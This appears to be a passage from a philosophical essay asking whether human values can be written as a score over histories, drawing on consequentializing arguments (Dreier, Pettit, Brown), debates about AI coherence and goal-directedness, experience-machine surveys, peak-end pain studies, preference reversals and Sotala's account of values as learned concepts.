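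Ana's complete evaluation function would cover both the dull novel and the brilliant one, so it would distinguish honesty from jealousy, at least if the two motives ever lead to different rankings. But nobody has the complete function. We have a limited number of her choices, and we need concepts such as honesty to extend them to new cases.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider building the concepts into the function by scoring each option for honesty, helpfulness and so on, then combining the scores. They object that this assumes people can always trade their values off against one another, which would be false if some options were incomparable. They also object that the concepts are more complicated than the word "feature" suggests. For example, to judge whether Ana helped Ben, we have to work out what he was trying to do and whether her action brought him closer to it. This second objection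 is weaker, because a function can be complicated. It shows that the function is hard to write down, as a detector for pleasure would be.

Their own model of a decision has three stages, which they call evaluate, commensurate and decide. Suppose someone has to choose between a democracy where she may fall into poverty and a rich country with no political freedom. She first evaluates each country separately for freedom and for security. She then tries to weigh the two against each other, which may give her a complete ranking or leave the countries unranked. Finally, she chooses. People often act from habit instead of going through all the stages. When the weighing succeeds in every case, the result may be an ordinary evaluation function. Unlike such a function, the model keeps the separate evaluations and allows the weighing to fail.

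Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues develop the same criticism in *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025). Someone who puts her career before her relationships may be ambitious, or may be giving in to pressure from other people, and her preferences look the same in both cases. Economists have tried to fix this by ignoring choices made under conditions such as addiction. But they have to decide which conditions to exclude, and preferences alone don't settle that, because an addict's preference for the drug looks like any other until we bring in some view of what is good for him.

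Preferences also don't capture how values relate to each other. Ana may value honesty because it makes trust possible, or value her health so that she can be there for her children. People use such connections when they argue. Suppose one group ranks free speech above content moderation and another ranks them the other way round. Their preferences differ, but if one group talks about the search for truth and the other about human dignity, they can discuss whether some policy would respect both. Edelman and colleagues suggest that a conflict between honesty and tact might lead someone to a broader value, such as respect for the person she is talking to, which explains when each should come first.

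Edelman and colleagues prefer what they call thick models of value, which include some account of what values are and how they are connected. One such model defines values as "criteria, used in choice, which are not merely instrumental". Researchers using it interviewed people about how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. They asked what people would pay attention to in wording the reply, such as whether it was kind or supportive, rather than asking for a verdict or a slogan. This definition fits honesty well, but it fits the cherished wood less well, because Ana loves the wood itself, which isn't a criterion for choosing anything. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

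The practice they criticise is common. Smart and colleagues read 94 papers about aligning AI with human values. They found that 79 per cent neither defined nor described values, and 82 per cent used preferences as a stand-in for them. The sample favours this result because they chose it from papers that cite four influential works, including early studies of training AI on people's preferences. The percentages are also rough. When two of the researchers read the same paper, they agreed about whether it defined values 75 per cent of the time, but their agreement after correcting for chance was only 0.22 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They agreed about 86 per cent of the time on whether a paper based values on preferences or principles.

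Most of these criticisms apply to decision utility rather than to the hedonic sum. Hedonic utilitarians can explain why one history is better than another, but only by saying that it contains a greater balance of pleasure over pain. If Ana were asked why she told Ben the truth about his novel, she would say that he deserved to know, or that friends don't flatter each other. A hedonist has to treat each of these reasons as either a way of getting more pleasure or a mistake.

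## Can every value be rewritten as a score for histories?

Five of Ana's colleagues in a shoe shop are each about to lie to a customer. She can stop all five by telling them one lie, that the manager is listening. Ana values honesty, so she refuses. If valuing honesty meant wanting as few lies as possible, her refusal would be a mistake, because it leads to five lies instead of one. Many people would say she made no mistake and did what an honest person does.

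Philip Pettit's *Non-Consequentialism and Universalizability* (2000) distinguishes two ways of responding to a value. We promote a value when we do whatever leads to the most of it overall. We honour it (he also says "instantiate") when we live up to it ourselves, even if the world contains less of it as a result. A pacifist who honours non-violence never fights, while one who promotes it would fight a war to end all wars. The two kinds of pacifist often agree in practice. The Quakers, who honoured non-violence, and Bertrand Russell, who promoted it, both opposed the First World War and disagreed only over the Second.

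Ana honours honesty instead of promoting it the way hedonic utilitarians promote pleasure. We can still write a score for histories that matches her refusal, although such scores seem suited only to promoting a value.

### A score for honesty

Suppose a history loses 1 point for every lie anyone tells. Refusing to lie then scores −5 and lying scores −1, so this function ranks lying higher.

To match Ana's refusal, we can subtract another 100 points for every lie she tells. Refusing still scores −5, but lying now scores −101. V can depend on the lie itself, as well as its results, because a history contains everything that happens, including Ana's acts. Pettit's *Direct Consequentialism, Unlimited* (2024) similarly counts anything a person brings about by acting as a consequence, whether or not she causes it. One of his examples is breaking an earlier promise.

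Now suppose Ana herself will tell the five lies next week unless she tells one today, perhaps because a lie today would get her out of a job that requires her to deceive people. With the extra penalty on all her lies, refusing scores −505 and lying scores −101, so lying gets the higher score. Someone who wants to be honest over her life as a whole may accept this. But Pettit notes a stricter way to honour a value, which is to live up to it at every moment, even if that means living up to it less over a whole life. If Ana honours honesty in this way, the extra penalty must apply only to the lies she tells today.

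| What lowers the score | Five lies by colleagues: refuse / lie | Five later lies by Ana: refuse / lie |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for every lie | −5 / −1 | −5 / −1 |
| The same, plus 100 for every lie Ana tells | −5 / −101 | −505 / −101 |
| The same as the top row, plus 100 for every lie Ana tells today | −5 / −101 | −5 / −101 |

Only the function in the bottom row favours refusing in both cases. If L(h) is the number of lies in history h, and Lᵢ,ₜ(h) is the number that person i tells at time t, we can write it as

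Vᵢ,ₜ(h) = −L(h) − 100·Lᵢ,ₜ(h).

This is a different function for each person and each time. Ana's function for today gives −101 to a history whose only lie is one she tells today, and −1 to a history whose only lie is one Ben tells today. Ben's function swaps these scores, and no single V can rank the two histories both ways. Similarly, Ana's function for today ranks her lying today as worse than her lying next Friday, while her function for next Friday ranks them the other way. Philosophers call an evaluation agent-neutral if it is the same whoever makes it, as the hedonic sum is, and agent-relative if it refers to the person making it.

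However we describe the forbidden kind of lie, we can imagine a case in which one lie of that kind prevents five others. Suppose we avoid mentioning Ana by taking off an extra 100 points for every lie that anybody tells to prevent other lies. If her five colleagues would lie only to sell more shoes, refusing scores −5 and lying scores −101, whoever does the scoring. But if each colleague would also be lying to prevent other people's lies, and would fail, refusing scores −505 and lying still scores −101, so the neutral function again ranks Ana's lie above her refusal.

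The reference to time also causes trouble. Suppose Ana knows on Monday that on Friday she will be able to prevent five of her colleagues' lies by telling one of her own. Friday's function scores refusing at −5 and lying at −101. Monday's function has no extra penalty for a lie on Friday, so it scores refusing at −5 and lying at −1. If a pill on Monday would make her lie on Friday, Monday's function ranks taking it above not taking it. An honest person would hardly take the pill, so we would need to add a penalty for Ana making herself lie later.

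### Why philosophers rewrite values

Philosophers call this rewriting consequentializing, because it turns a view that seems opposed to consequentialism into a version of it. James Dreier described the general method in 1993, in a passage that *Consequentialize This* (Brown 2011) quotes. We take the features of an act that are relevant under a moral view and count them among the act's consequences. If breaking promises is forbidden under that view, we count a broken promise as a bad consequence.

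The penalty of 100 for Ana's lie is large but not absolute, since under it she should still lie to prevent 102 lies. To represent an absolute ban, Dreier gives avoiding the forbidden act priority over everything else. A single score can still represent this priority when outcomes are certain, because lies and broken promises come in whole numbers, like Ana's hours of poetry.

Dreier wanted to free common-sense morality from what he called a stigma. Its defenders seem forced to say that we should sometimes do less good than we could, which sounds paradoxical. After the rewriting, they can say that Ana does the most good relative to her. Douglas Portmore has defended a similar strategy that also uses agent-relative rankings.

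Pettit agrees that honouring a neutral value amounts to promoting an agent-relative one. For example, someone who honours respect promotes her own respectful conduct. But he reserves the word "consequentialism" for views on which the good is neutral, because consequentialism began as a generalisation of utilitarianism, which gives everyone the same aim.

Pettit also argues that people who honour values cannot avoid this relativity, even if they never write down a function. If Ana thinks it is right for her to refuse to lie, she must think it would be right for anyone in the same circumstances. Calling an act right also commits her to having some reason to prefer that it happen. So if she thinks it is right for each of her colleagues not to lie, she has a reason to prefer that none of them lies, and the best way to get what she prefers is to lie herself. She can avoid this conclusion only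 by treating "right" as we treat "prudent". If saving money is prudent for Ben, he has a reason to prefer that he save, but Ana doesn't thereby have one. Pettit considers this a substantial drawback of honouring values, though he does not say that it is decisive.

Agent-relative functions also fit badly with the claim that V measures how good a history is. Ana's and Ben's functions rank the same two histories in opposite orders, though neither person has made a mistake. The score of −101 doesn't measure how good the history is for Ana either, because she might profit from the lie. The functions make more sense as claims about what each person should choose.

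*Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View* argues that even agent-neutral consequentialism is compatible with bans like Ana's if we assess states from a first-person point of view. But to assess a history this way, Ana needs to know which person in it she is. A function can't use that information if its only input is a neutral description of the history.

### What we cannot rewrite

Some consequentialists suspect that we can rewrite every moral view. Brown proves that we can't, if we define consequentialism strictly. In his model, a moral view determines which histories a person may choose from any finite set. The view is consequentialist if there is exactly one complete and transitive ranking of histories such that people may always choose the highest-ranked histories available and no others. He proves that this holds if and only if the view meets three conditions:

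1. Agent neutrality: which histories someone may choose from a given set does not depend on who is choosing.
2. No moral dilemmas: there is always at least one history that she may choose.
3. Dominance: if she may choose A but not B when both are available, then she may never choose B when A is available.

Any such ranking clearly guarantees all three. To prove the converse, Brown constructs a ranking by calling B at least as good as A if a person may choose B when A is the only alternative. Because there are no dilemmas, this ranks every pair. To see that the ranking is transitive, suppose that B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, but C is not at least as good as A:

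1. When only A and C are available, she may choose A but not C. By dominance, she may not choose C when all three are available.
2. If she could choose B from all three, dominance would stop her from choosing C over B. But we assumed that she may choose C over B, so she may not choose B from all three.
3. The same reasoning about A and B shows that she may not choose A from all three.
4. She may therefore choose nothing, which is a moral dilemma, and we assumed that there are none.

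Ana's honesty can't be represented by an agent-neutral score, which would rank histories the same way for everyone. She must choose a history in which only Ben lies over one in which only she lies, and Ben, if he values honesty in the same way, must make the opposite choice.

Brown considers ranking pairs made up of a history and a person, which would bring both choices under one ranking. We could then say that Ana and Ben both promote honesty, each in their own way, as two runners in a race both aim at winning. But no choice depends on how one of Ana's pairs compares with one of Ben's, so we can rearrange those comparisons without affecting what anyone should do. Many different rankings therefore fit. Brown concludes that on agent-relative views there is no single thing, the good, that we should all maximise.

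This argument depends on requiring exactly one ranking. A consequentializer could reply that the extra rankings differ only in comparisons that nobody uses, just as von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities can differ in their zero and unit. Brown argues convincingly that Ana and Ben are not maximising the same good, but this does not show that Ana's values have no function. He also assumes that anyone could face a choice between any histories. He admits that if we considered only realistic choices, the histories open to Ana might never be open to Ben, and agent neutrality would then rule nothing out.

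The other two conditions exclude different views. Suppose Ana believes that breaking a promise is always wrong, but she has promised to spend Friday evening with Ben and also with Carl, and she can't do both. On her view, whatever she does is wrong, so she faces a moral dilemma. No scoring function can reproduce this verdict if choosing an option with the highest score is always right, because any finite set of options has at least one with the highest score.

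Allowing some histories to be incomparable does not help much. In Brown's example, Salisbury Cathedral and Stonehenge are both impressive, but neither is more impressive than the other. Someone who has promised to show you a sight that no other in Britain surpasses can keep the promise by taking you to the cathedral. Brown argues that a consequentialist should likewise permit every option that is not worse than any other, and a finite set of options always contains at least one such option.

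Dominance excludes satisficing views, which permit any option that is good enough. Suppose Ana may choose any history with at least 80 per cent of the total well-being of the best one available. If the totals are 100, 80 and 120, she needs at least 96, so she may choose 100 but not 80. If the third total is 60 instead of 120, she needs only 80, so she may choose either 100 or 80. Whether she may choose 80 when 100 is available therefore depends on the third option.

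Someone who satisfices can still use V to score histories, so her view conflicts with the idea that we should maximise V but is compatible with the idea that a value can be a function. In Brown's terminology, she has no theory of "the good", because he defines the good as what we should maximise.

Ted Sider's self-other utilitarianism also breaks dominance, because it lets people give up their own well-being even when nobody gains from it. Ana may choose an option that gives the highest total either for everyone or for everyone except her. Suppose she can give 1 unit of well-being each to herself and Ben, 1 unit to Ben alone, or 1 unit to herself alone. She may choose either of the first two but not the third. Without the first option, the other two tie for the highest total for everyone, so she may now choose to benefit only herself.

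Brown thinks these limits are good news for consequentialists, because a theory compatible with every moral view would be empty. He also suggests another way for their opponents to avoid Dreier's stigma. They can deny that there is any such thing as the good in his sense, instead of saying that we should sometimes do less good than we could.

### When a score rules nothing out

Brown's proof concerns what people may choose from every possible set of histories. A function that fits only what one person actually does is much easier to find. We can give 1 to any history in which the person does exactly what they actually do, and 0 to every other, as with the function that fitted the purchases of apples and oranges. The same construction is behind the AI researcher Rohin Shah's argument in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, which responds to a claim that advanced AI systems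 will pursue goals because their choices will fit a utility function. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Katja Grace, 2021) restates the construction, but disagrees with Shah about what to expect from such systems.

AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* notes that any history of behaviour is consistent with a function that rates that history highest. If Ana lies on Monday, tells the truth on Tuesday and stands on her head on Wednesday, she perfectly maximises a function of this kind. If she had stayed in bed on Wednesday, a different function would have fitted equally well. We could even write one for a stone rolling down a hill. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls Shah's argument technically sound but claims that he misses a connection between utility functions and goals.

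This does not contradict Brown, because a person lives through only one history. To show that Ana satisfices, we had to compare what she may do in two choices that share some options. If the options are complete histories, she never faces the same ones twice. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms likewise apply to preferences among all possible lotteries, most of which nobody will ever offer her.

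In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, Richard Ngo (2019) asks whether the claim would have more content if people valued states instead of histories. He imagines someone who pays $50 to travel from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. If she values histories, she may prefer histories with round trips. If each state has a fixed value for her, and she could have stayed where she was, it is natural to say she wasted $150.

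But this restriction excludes reasonable values, as the forgotten theft showed. Ngo gives the example of a writer who wants at least one person to read her book every year for the next thousand years. He also cites Shah's example of a musician who wants to play a whole song and would not be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing he had played the rest. Ngo thinks people who follow duties or virtues, as almost everyone does to some extent, also care about histories.

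The restriction also fails to exclude the round trip. The traveller never returns to exactly the same state, because she is older and has new memories. A function of states could give a very high value to being in San Francisco with those memories. In everyday life we ignore such differences, though no axiom requires us to. If someone refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later, we call her inconsistent, even though the second offer leads to a state in which she has an ice cream and remembers refusing one.

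Ngo concludes that the claim has content only if we classify outcomes by the features that people consider important. He would rather stop using formal consistency to predict behaviour and use Shah's looser idea of goal-directedness, which openly relies on judgement. Ngo has since said he is no longer confident that his definitions based on states and histories are useful, though he stands by the broad argument.

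His remedy can also work for functions of histories. Suppose a function gives 1 to every history in which somebody reads the book each year for a thousand years, and 0 to the rest. It is not a function of single states, but it still rules out some behaviour. If the writer could have kept the book in print but burned every copy, she has not maximised it, whatever else she remembers or enjoys. The function can rule this out because we decided in advance which differences between histories matter.

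We also have to restrict how the function changes. As Ngo points out, no theorem requires someone to keep the same function over time. If Ana could adopt any new function each morning, we could again find functions to fit whatever she did. Her strict honesty function changes every day, but by a fixed rule, so she still may not tell a lie today to prevent five tomorrow. And we have to exclude the function that gives every history the same score, because every choice maximises it.

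### What hedonic utilitarianism rules out

The hedonic sum meets all these requirements, once we know how pleasant each moment is. An unrestricted function could allow each of the following, but the hedonic sum rules them out:

- Two histories contain exactly the same pleasures and pains, but one is better because nobody in it tells a lie.
- A history gets better or worse when Ana and Ben exchange all their experiences.
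- An hour of pleasure on Tuesday is worth more than an equally intense hour on Friday.
- Somebody gains a pleasure, nobody else's experience changes, and the history gets worse.

It also commits hedonists to a verdict about Ana's lie in the shop. Suppose her lie would make her colleagues nervous, causing 6 units of pain. If she refuses, her colleagues will tell five lies, each causing a customer 2 units. Lying then scores −6 and refusing scores −10, so she should lie. If each customer would suffer only 1 unit, refusing scores −5 and she should refuse. Who lies and how many lies are told don't matter in themselves. Someone who thinks Ana should refuse in both cases has a reason to reject hedonic utilitarianism. Ana's choice can't give anyone a reason to reject Shah's function, because we choose the function to fit whatever she does.

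The hedonic sum keeps this content only if we can find out how pleasant people's experiences are without looking at their choices. If we inferred from Ana's refusal that refusing must have produced the most pleasure, the sum would fit any conduct as easily as Shah's function does.

A consequentializer can reply that a function may be useful even if it explains nothing. Brown defines consequentialism as a claim about which acts are right, and leaves open whether they are right because of their outcomes. A function can also save space, since ten numbers can replace the 45 pairwise comparisons among ten histories. Rewriting Ana's honesty also made two of its features easier to see. It has to refer to her and to the present, and with a penalty of 100 she should lie to prevent 102 lies. If she objects to lying in that case, she can raise the penalty or decide that her ban is absolute.

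This is a good reply when the function is simpler than the judgments it represents. The formula for strict honesty is simple, and we can apply it to cases that Ana has never considered, but we learn nothing about new cases from Shah's function.

Even the simple formula may misrepresent Ana's reasons. The extra penalty makes her look concerned with her own record, when she may have refused because her colleagues trust her. Consequentializers who claim only to match her verdicts can accept this misrepresentation. Hedonists can accept it less easily, because they also claim to explain what makes one history better than another.

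## Is pleasure what people value, and do they add it up?

We invented Ana and her refusal to lie, but philosophers and psychologists have asked real people what they would choose, what they remember as painful and which populations they think are better. The results are more direct evidence about whether V describes what people care about and how they choose than about whether it describes what is good.

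### The experience machine

In 1974, Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give you any experience you wanted. You would float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, and you would think you were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick expected most people to refuse. If they cared only about pleasure, they should accept, because the machine offers more of it than ordinary life.

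Nozick retold the story in 1989 with fewer distractions, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* explains. In this version, you enter the machine for the rest of your life and forget that you did. Friendly beings from another galaxy run the machines, and other people may use them too, so you don't need to stay behind to help anyone.

In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers 2013), 66 of 79 first-year students given the 1974 version preferred reality. In *Nozick's experience machine* (Hindriks and Douven 2018), which used a shorter version, 71 per cent did. But about a third of Weijers's students who refused gave reasons the story rules out, such as fear that the machine would break down. Others dreaded coming out every two years, as the 1974 version requires. A hedonist could share either worry, because both are about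 losing pleasure. In a 2018 study by Guido Löhr, 46 per cent of the philosophers who chose reality had misread or resisted the story in some way, compared with 39 per cent of other people.

Refusals may also come from status quo bias, an irrational preference for things to stay as they are. To test this, De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, reversed the story and asked students to imagine that they had been in a machine all their lives and could choose to leave. Some were told that their real life was in a maximum-security prison, and others that they were a multimillionaire artist in Monaco.

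Weijers tried to remove the bias from both sides. In his version, a stranger called Boris has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality without noticing the switches, and nearly all his best experiences came from the machine. The students said which life would be best for Boris from now on. Rowland's *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (2017) kept Boris but made his two possible lives equally happy. Weijers's *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018) asked people about themselves again, and one version added that all their family and friends had already entered their own machines.

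| Version | Study | Participants | Favoured the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nozick's 1974 story | Weijers | 79 students | 16% |
| You are in a machine, and reality is a prison | de Brigard | 24 students | 87% |
| You are in a machine, and reality is a rich life in Monaco | de Brigard | 24 students | 50% |
| Boris, with the machine far more enjoyable | Weijers | about 80 students | 54.5% |
| Boris, with both lives equally happy | Rowland | 81 people online | 10% |
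| You, with the machine far more enjoyable | Weijers | 140 people online | 42% |
| The same, but family and friends have entered their own machines | Weijers | 101 people online | 68% |

Status quo bias seems to be real, but it explains only some of these differences. Support for the machine rises by about 40 percentage points between Nozick's story and the first Boris story. Weijers attributes 12 of these points, less than a third, to removing the status quo, another 12 to choosing for a stranger, and 16 to removing other distractions. In an earlier experiment, removing the status quo also made a difference of 12 points, from 48 per cent of 93 students to 60 per cent of 124.

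Neither a desire for pleasure nor a desire for reality easily explains the Monaco result. Life as a millionaire artist would presumably be both very pleasant and real, so people who value either should leave the machine, yet half the students stayed. They may have been biased towards the life they knew, or attached to the people in it. Basil Smith raised the second possibility in 2011, and Weijers's last two versions support it, because reality appeals much less when staying in it no longer means staying with family and friends.

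A hedonist might welcome this, because it suggests that people don't care much about reality as such. But the machine in these versions supplies enhanced copies of everyone you love, so someone who stays for the sake of the real people wants more than the pleasure of their company. She might be thinking of how much they would miss her, and a hedonic utilitarian would count that, although Weijers asked people to ignore effects on others.

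Rowland's result is the hardest to reconcile with hedonism as a description of what people value. A hedonist should think it makes no difference which life Boris chooses, so she would have no reason to tick one box over the other. But 73 of the 81 participants ticked reality, and only one of them said it made no difference. Of the eight who ticked the machine, seven had ticked it by mistake or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

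Rowland suggests that many people value both pleasure and reality but give pleasure more weight. This fits most of the table, since people choose reality when the pleasures are equal and often give it up when the machine offers much more pleasure. His test can't measure how much weight they give to reality, because when the pleasures are equal, even a tiny preference for reality would settle the choice.

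There are two ways to defend the claim that people care only about pleasure. The first is that people refuse to plug in because the thought of it distresses them now, just as some people avoid the dentist and suffer more later. This might explain some refusals of Nozick's offer, but it explains Rowland's result less well, since his participants were choosing for Boris. The second is that being wrong about our surroundings usually leads to trouble, so we dislike it even in a story where it can't. This plausibly explains where the dislike comes from, but someone who dislikes illusion even when it doesn't reduce their pleasure has come to care about something besides pleasure.

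Hindriks and Douven also tested two pills in place of the machine, one that provides the experiences and one that improves a person's overall functioning. More people accepted the pills, so part of the resistance seems to be to the tanks and electrodes. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still attributes the resistance to status quo bias and risk aversion, and points out that people find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life. This example gives him less support than he needs, because most of the other characters in Second Life belong to real people, and someone can care a great deal whether her friends exist without minding that she meets them as avatars.

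### Choosing against happiness

In 2012, the economists Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz, Miles Kimball and Alex Rees-Jones published a study of choices more ordinary than whether to enter a tank. One was between a job that pays $80,000 and allows seven and a half hours of sleep a night, and a job that pays $140,000 but allows only six. The economists asked people which option would make them happier and which they would choose. The two answers agreed a little over 80 per cent of the time.

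The disagreements were partly systematic. People tended to choose options that they expected to give them more purpose, more control over their lives, higher status or a happier family, even after the researchers adjusted for how happy people expected each option to make them. A hedonic utilitarian can count the family's happiness, which is part of V, but she can't count purpose or status unless they bring somebody pleasure.

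The choices were also hypothetical, and their agreement with predicted happiness doesn't show that people choose an option because it will make them happier. If Ana values honesty, she will expect to feel better after telling the truth, and her choice will match her prediction even though honesty is what she cares about.

### Do people add up moments?

A person who wants the least total pain has to judge her past experiences correctly. Kahneman and colleagues call her later judgment of an episode its remembered utility, to distinguish it from the total pain or pleasure she felt from moment to moment.

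In their best-known experiment, 32 people held a hand in cold water twice. The short trial lasted 60 seconds at 14°C. The long trial began with the same 60 seconds and continued for another 30 while the water slowly warmed to 15°C, which is still unpleasant. Half the participants had the long trial first, and everyone switched hands for the second trial. The researchers then said there would be a third trial and let the participants choose which of the first two it would repeat. Of the 32 participants, 69 per cent chose the long trial. In a second experiment with 37 new people, 65 per cent chose it.

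Participants in the first experiment recorded their pain on a scale from 0 to 14. For 21 of them, the pain fell by at least two points during the extra half-minute, from an average of 8.5 to 4.4. Seventeen of these 21 chose the long trial, compared with only five of the other eleven.

If the pain stayed at 8.5 for the first minute of both trials and then fell steadily to 4.4 in the long one, multiplying pain by seconds gives a total of 510 for the short trial and about 704 for the long one. But the average of the worst and last moments is 8.5 for the short trial and 6.45 for the long one. Kahneman and colleagues' peak-end rule uses this average, which predicts what people remember much better than the total does.

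The participants seem to have compared their memories of the two trials and picked the one they disliked less. They did not want more pain, since they took their hands out as soon as they could and none described the last half-minute as pleasant. Most of them also knew which trial had lasted longer. Unpleasant sounds had the same effect. Many people preferred ten seconds of loud noise followed by four quieter seconds to the ten loud seconds alone, and they did not learn to avoid the longer noise over ten choices.

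The rule also held in a Toronto hospital, where patients rated their discomfort every minute during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel, and afterwards rated the total amount of pain. A correlation of 1 means that one measure predicts another perfectly, and 0 means that it doesn't help. These final ratings had a correlation of 0.67 with the peak-end average but only 0.03 with the length of the procedure, even though the length varied a lot (mean 23 minutes, standard deviation 13). In a later trial with 682 patients, doctors left the instrument in place for about a minute longer for a randomly chosen half. The patients in that half remembered the whole procedure as less bad than the others did.

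So people's choices do not always minimise their pain, even when pain is all that is at stake. But they may care about the total and fail to remember it accurately. When researchers described a short and a long trial side by side, almost everyone chose the short one. People also agree that duration matters when someone draws their attention to it. This evidence counts against defending the participants' choices by saying they thought an episode was better as a whole if it improved towards the end.

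Still, people who agree that extra pain makes an episode worse need not accept the hedonic sum. They can choose the shorter of two trials that start the same way without having any view about how to weigh intensity against duration. The experiments also involved short episodes in which people were passive and felt either pleasure or pain but not both, so people may not judge a holiday or a career by the same rule.

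In 2001, Ed Diener, Derrick Wirtz and Shigehiro Oishi tested how people judge whole lives. They described an imaginary woman, Jen, who was extremely happy until she died suddenly and painlessly. Adding five years that were pleasant but less happy than the rest made people rate her life lower. Adding five moderately bad years to a terrible life made people rate it higher. Whether Jen lived for 30 years or 60 made almost no difference to the ratings.

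Memory can't explain these judgments, since people had just read the description. Some of them may have thought, as Velleman does, that a life's value is more than the sum of its moments, and that a mild decline at the end makes a very good life worse. That would explain the effect of the last five years but not why another 30 happy years added so little. It seems more likely that people pictured a typical period of Jen's life and judged that. If so, they may not have considered how long she lived, and might change their minds if asked whether they would rather live for 30 happy years or 60.

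### Do people add up persons?

Lucius Caviola, David Althaus, Andreas Mogensen and Geoffrey Goodwin studied how people judge populations in nine experiments with 5,776 participants, published in 2022. Participants thought it good to create happy people and bad to create unhappy ones, as the hedonic sum implies. If happiness and suffering are equally intense, a plain sum counts a population as good on balance when happy people slightly outnumber unhappy ones, but participants wanted a larger majority. A hedonist could match this judgment by counting suffering more heavily than happiness, using a function such as Kahneman and colleagues' v, but she would have to give up the plain integral.

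Participants also cared about both the total and the average. This led many of them to a strange preference for adding suffering people to a world when the new people would suffer less than those already there. Suppose a world has 1,000 people who each suffer 100 units of pain. Adding another 1,000 who each suffer 50 raises the average from −100 to −75, but lowers the total from −100,000 to −150,000.

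People preferred the better total more strongly when the researchers prompted them to think carefully. This gives some support to the hedonist, who can say that people add when they are paying attention, as with the cold-water trials they saw side by side. But people who reflected did not simply become utilitarians. Thinking harder can correct an arithmetic mistake, and it can also make one side of the question easier to see than the other.

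### Wanting, liking and made-up preferences

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge has shown that a gap between choice and pleasure can also arise in the brain. He distinguishes liking, the pleasure an animal takes in something, from wanting, a motivation to get it that is close to craving. The two usually go together, but they depend on different processes, and one can be suppressed without the other.

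Rats lick their lips when they like a taste, such as sugar, and gape when they dislike one, such as something bitter. Rats that have lost nearly all the dopamine in the relevant parts of their brains will starve beside a full bowl of food, yet they still lick their lips when someone puts sugar in their mouths. Wanting can also come before liking. Rats normally dislike and avoid very salty tastes, but when their bodies run short of salt, they start to want it before they have tasted it in that condition and found that they now enjoy it.

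If human wanting works in the same way, pleasure and pain do not govern all our choices, contrary to what Bentham claimed. An addict can crave a drug that he hardly enjoys any more, so his choices, like those of the man with the toasters, are a poor guide to his pleasure. This does little to weaken the claim that pleasure is what matters, because many people would say that the addict has reason to regret a craving that brings him so little enjoyment.

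Some preferences may not exist until somebody asks about them. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found evidence for this in 1971 by offering people pairs of bets. Suppose one bet gives you an 8/9 chance of winning $4, and the other a 1/9 chance of winning $40. People usually choose the safer bet in pairs like this, but when asked what each bet is worth to them, they often put a higher price on the long shot. Lichtenstein and Slovic later got the same result with gamblers in a Las Vegas casino.

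No single ranking can represent both answers. Suppose Ben chooses the safe bet over the long shot, but says that the safe bet is worth $3.50 to him and the long shot $8. If those values are accurate, he likes the long shot as much as $8, prefers $8 to $3.50, and likes $3.50 as much as the safe bet. A single ranking would then have to put the long shot above the safe bet, which contradicts his choice.

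A common explanation is that people focus on the features of a bet that match the question. When they set a price, they focus on the $40 because it is also an amount of dollars, whereas they notice the chance of winning nothing more when they choose between bets. Slovic and others concluded that people often construct a preference when they need one instead of recalling one they already have. If so, someone who tries to measure Ben's utility function by asking him questions may partly create the preferences she is measuring.

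It is unclear how far this extends. Ben has probably never thought about what a 1/9 chance of $40 is worth, but he doesn't need to construct his dislike of toothache or his affection for Ana. The reversals are good evidence that we can't read a precise number from every answer, but weaker evidence that people have no settled values.

### Values as concepts with a learned charge

Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, starts from similar doubts about preferences and looks for a definition of human values that AI designers could use. He suggests that our values are concepts that group together situations in which we have received rewards, and that we come to value these concepts for their own sake. The brain marks such a concept with affect, a pleasant or unpleasant feeling that comes with thinking of it.

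The theory borrows a distinction from reinforcement learning. A reward is what a learner gets now, such as the taste of food. The value of a state is the reward that the learner can expect from there on, so a state can have a high value without being rewarding itself. Sotala puts these together in steps:

1. Evolution has given us rewards for things that helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, including food, but also play and some emotions.
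2. To learn from rewards, the brain has to recognise when a new situation is like an old one. It therefore forms concepts that group situations by what they lead to.
3. Each concept acquires a positive or negative feeling, which spreads to related concepts.
4. Some concepts keep their charge even when the original reward stops. These are the things we value for their own sake.

Suppose Ana's parents were warm when she told the truth and cold when she lied, so the idea of honesty became pleasant to her. Her parents no longer reward her, but she still winces at the thought of lying to a customer.

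Sotala offers several kinds of evidence. A program that learned to play Atari games formed internal representations that placed positions of similar value close together, even if they looked different on the screen. The feelings that teenagers attach to images of risky behaviour predict how much they engage in it. People attacked in a street may come to fear the street itself. Someone with a phobia of snakes may start to avoid zoos, and later any occasion on which a friend might suggest visiting one.

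The theory also explains how people extend their values to new cases. American law once held that a landowner owned the space above his land without limit. Once aeroplanes were invented, this would have made every long flight a series of trespasses. Congress declared the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. If we know what people liked about owning land, we can see that they lose little when aeroplanes fly over it, whereas a bare preference for unlimited ownership gives no guidance about such a change.

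If Sotala is right, hedonists have confused how we came to have our values with what we value. Rewards, many of them pleasures, taught Ana to value honesty, but she now values honesty itself. This would also explain why people are reluctant to enter the experience machine. A person who has learned to love her friends will be reluctant to exchange them for copies, even if she came to love them through pleasure.

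The theory has gaps, some of which Sotala points out. It isn't yet specific enough to make new predictions. It doesn't fully explain why people act against their own higher-order desires, as when an addict takes a drug he wishes he didn't want. And because wanting and liking can occur separately, affect may carry only part of what the brain has learned. Sotala concentrates on liking because wanting without liking seems closer to compulsion than to value, but he calls this a preliminary conjecture.

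Sotala's definition also seems too broad. Someone with a snake phobia has a concept of snakes with a strong negative charge, but she may think that there is nothing bad about snakes and pay a therapist to remove the feeling. To exclude the phobia, the definition needs a condition like Raibley's, that a person must take her attitude to represent who she is.

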